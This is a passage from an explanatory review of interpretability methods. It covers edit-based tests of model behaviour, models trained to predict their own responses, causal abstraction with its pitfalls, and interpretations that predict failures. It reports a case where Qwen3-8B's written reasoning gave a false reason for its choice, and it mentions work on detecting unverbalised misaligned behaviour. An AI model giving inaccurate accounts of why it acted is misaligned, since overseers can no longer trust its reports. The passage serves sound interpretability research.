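CHIVE also measures how often a behaviour occurs, not what would have happened in a particular response. In Pearl's terms, its questions are about doing, although Karvonen and colleagues call the edits counterfactual. As in the aspirin trials, two rates give only a range for how many individual cases would have turned out differently. The range is narrow for Gemma's mistake because the effect is so large. If the rates of 26 in 30 and 1 in 30 are exact, at least 96% of Gemma's wrong answers would have been right with the parameters renamed. Researchers could also check a single response by rerunning it with the same random numbers, though the result might depend on how the program uses those numbers to choose words.

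### Models that predict themselves

The reason a model gives for its behavior may not be the real one. In another of the CHIVE investigations, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

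Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve on this by training two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. Each model read one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, then answered yes or no. Both models became much better at this on new investigations, including ones that used prompts from a different source. Their AUCs came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it read the same conversations.

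The training also helped on a task it didn't include. People described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, sometimes adding their own opinion. The models had to say whether their verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had made a difference and 9% of cases where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B correctly answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference, up from 0% before training.

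A model that predicts itself this well might have special access to its own workings, or it might have learned about itself from the examples, as another model could. To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen3-8B's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The researchers therefore found no sign of special access, although Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find it with the same two models on a narrower task.

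Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they were often specific, confident and wrong. A model can therefore learn to answer many what-if questions about itself without learning to explain itself reliably.

### Swapping values inside a model

Editing a prompt tests a claim about what a model does. To test a claim about how the model does it, researchers can use causal abstraction. They propose a simple mechanism, then change values inside the model and check whether its output changes as the mechanism implies.

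Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (a + b) + c, adding the first two numbers before the third. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The output is 6, and the proposed intermediate sum, a + b, is 3.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 7. The output is 16, and the intermediate sum is 9.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the internal values that supposedly hold a + b with the ones from the second run.
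4. Compare the output with what the proposed mechanism gives, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If those values held b + c instead, the output would be 1 + 12 = 13. If the network didn't use them, the output would still be 6.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the mechanism's. Researchers usually have to search for the right internal values, so they use some pairs of inputs for the search and measure the accuracy on others. This makes the accuracy a held-out score for predictions about interventions.

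Even a perfect score doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several mechanisms can pass the test for the same network. For example, suppose the network stores a, b and c in one layer and adds all three at once in the next. The researcher can describe the stored numbers by a + b, a − b and c, which contain the same information. For the input 1, 2 and 3, these are 3, −1 and 3. If the researcher changes a + b to 9 and keeps a − b at −1, a and b become 4 and 5. The network then adds 4, 5 and 3 to get 12, as the mechanism requires.

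This works for every pair of inputs, so (a + b) + c scores 100%. So does a + (b + c), for the same reason, even though the network computes neither a + b nor b + c as a separate step. Either mechanism is good enough for predicting the effects of these swaps, but the score is no evidence that the network uses one rather than the other.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result. The researcher above described the layer using sums and differences, which are linear. If researchers can use any reversible function, however complicated, then under certain assumptions any mechanism that gives the right answers fits any network that gives them. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that would produce it. A sufficiently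 complicated function can then work out the intermediate value itself and choose an internal state that leads to the required output, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

The theorem shows that such functions exist, but not that anyone could find them from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn some. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed mechanism first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. With complicated functions, this mechanism scored 100% on language models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task. With linear functions, it came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

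One response is to allow only linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends causal abstraction, reports that no pretrained language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. That gives the restriction some support, but researchers have mostly looked for linear representations, and they have found non-linear ones in small networks. Another precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the mechanism scores equally well there, the score is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

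### Interpretations that predict failures

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpreting a model could help people evaluate it in ways that its test scores can't. When two models have the same score, a good interpretation could identify the one likely to fail on new inputs. To do this, interpretations would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures before anyone observes them.

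One of their examples is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model uses the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Responding to doctors would mean that the model treats doctors as male by default, while responding to men would not. The researcher could distinguish the two with a sentence that clearly describes a female doctor, since the neuron should be active only if it responds to doctors.

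Lee and colleagues think many current interpretations would fail this kind of test. In one case, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature linked to a model's refusals in chat conversations, but the feature didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

The explanation of Gemma's mistake can be tested in the same way. Gemma's results for "upper" and "lower" are accommodation, because the agent used them to write the explanation. But the explanation also implies that Gemma will tend to misstate the range of a similar function whose parameters are called "ceiling" and "floor", and someone could write down that prediction before testing it.

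Some prominent research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

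These decisions show what the teams expect to be useful soon, which is only weak evidence about whether a complete explanation is possible. Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, at least 99% of them were. One way to test the hypothesis would be to give a predictor descriptions of the relevant neurons and see whether it predicts the effects of edits better than a predictor that has read only the conversation.
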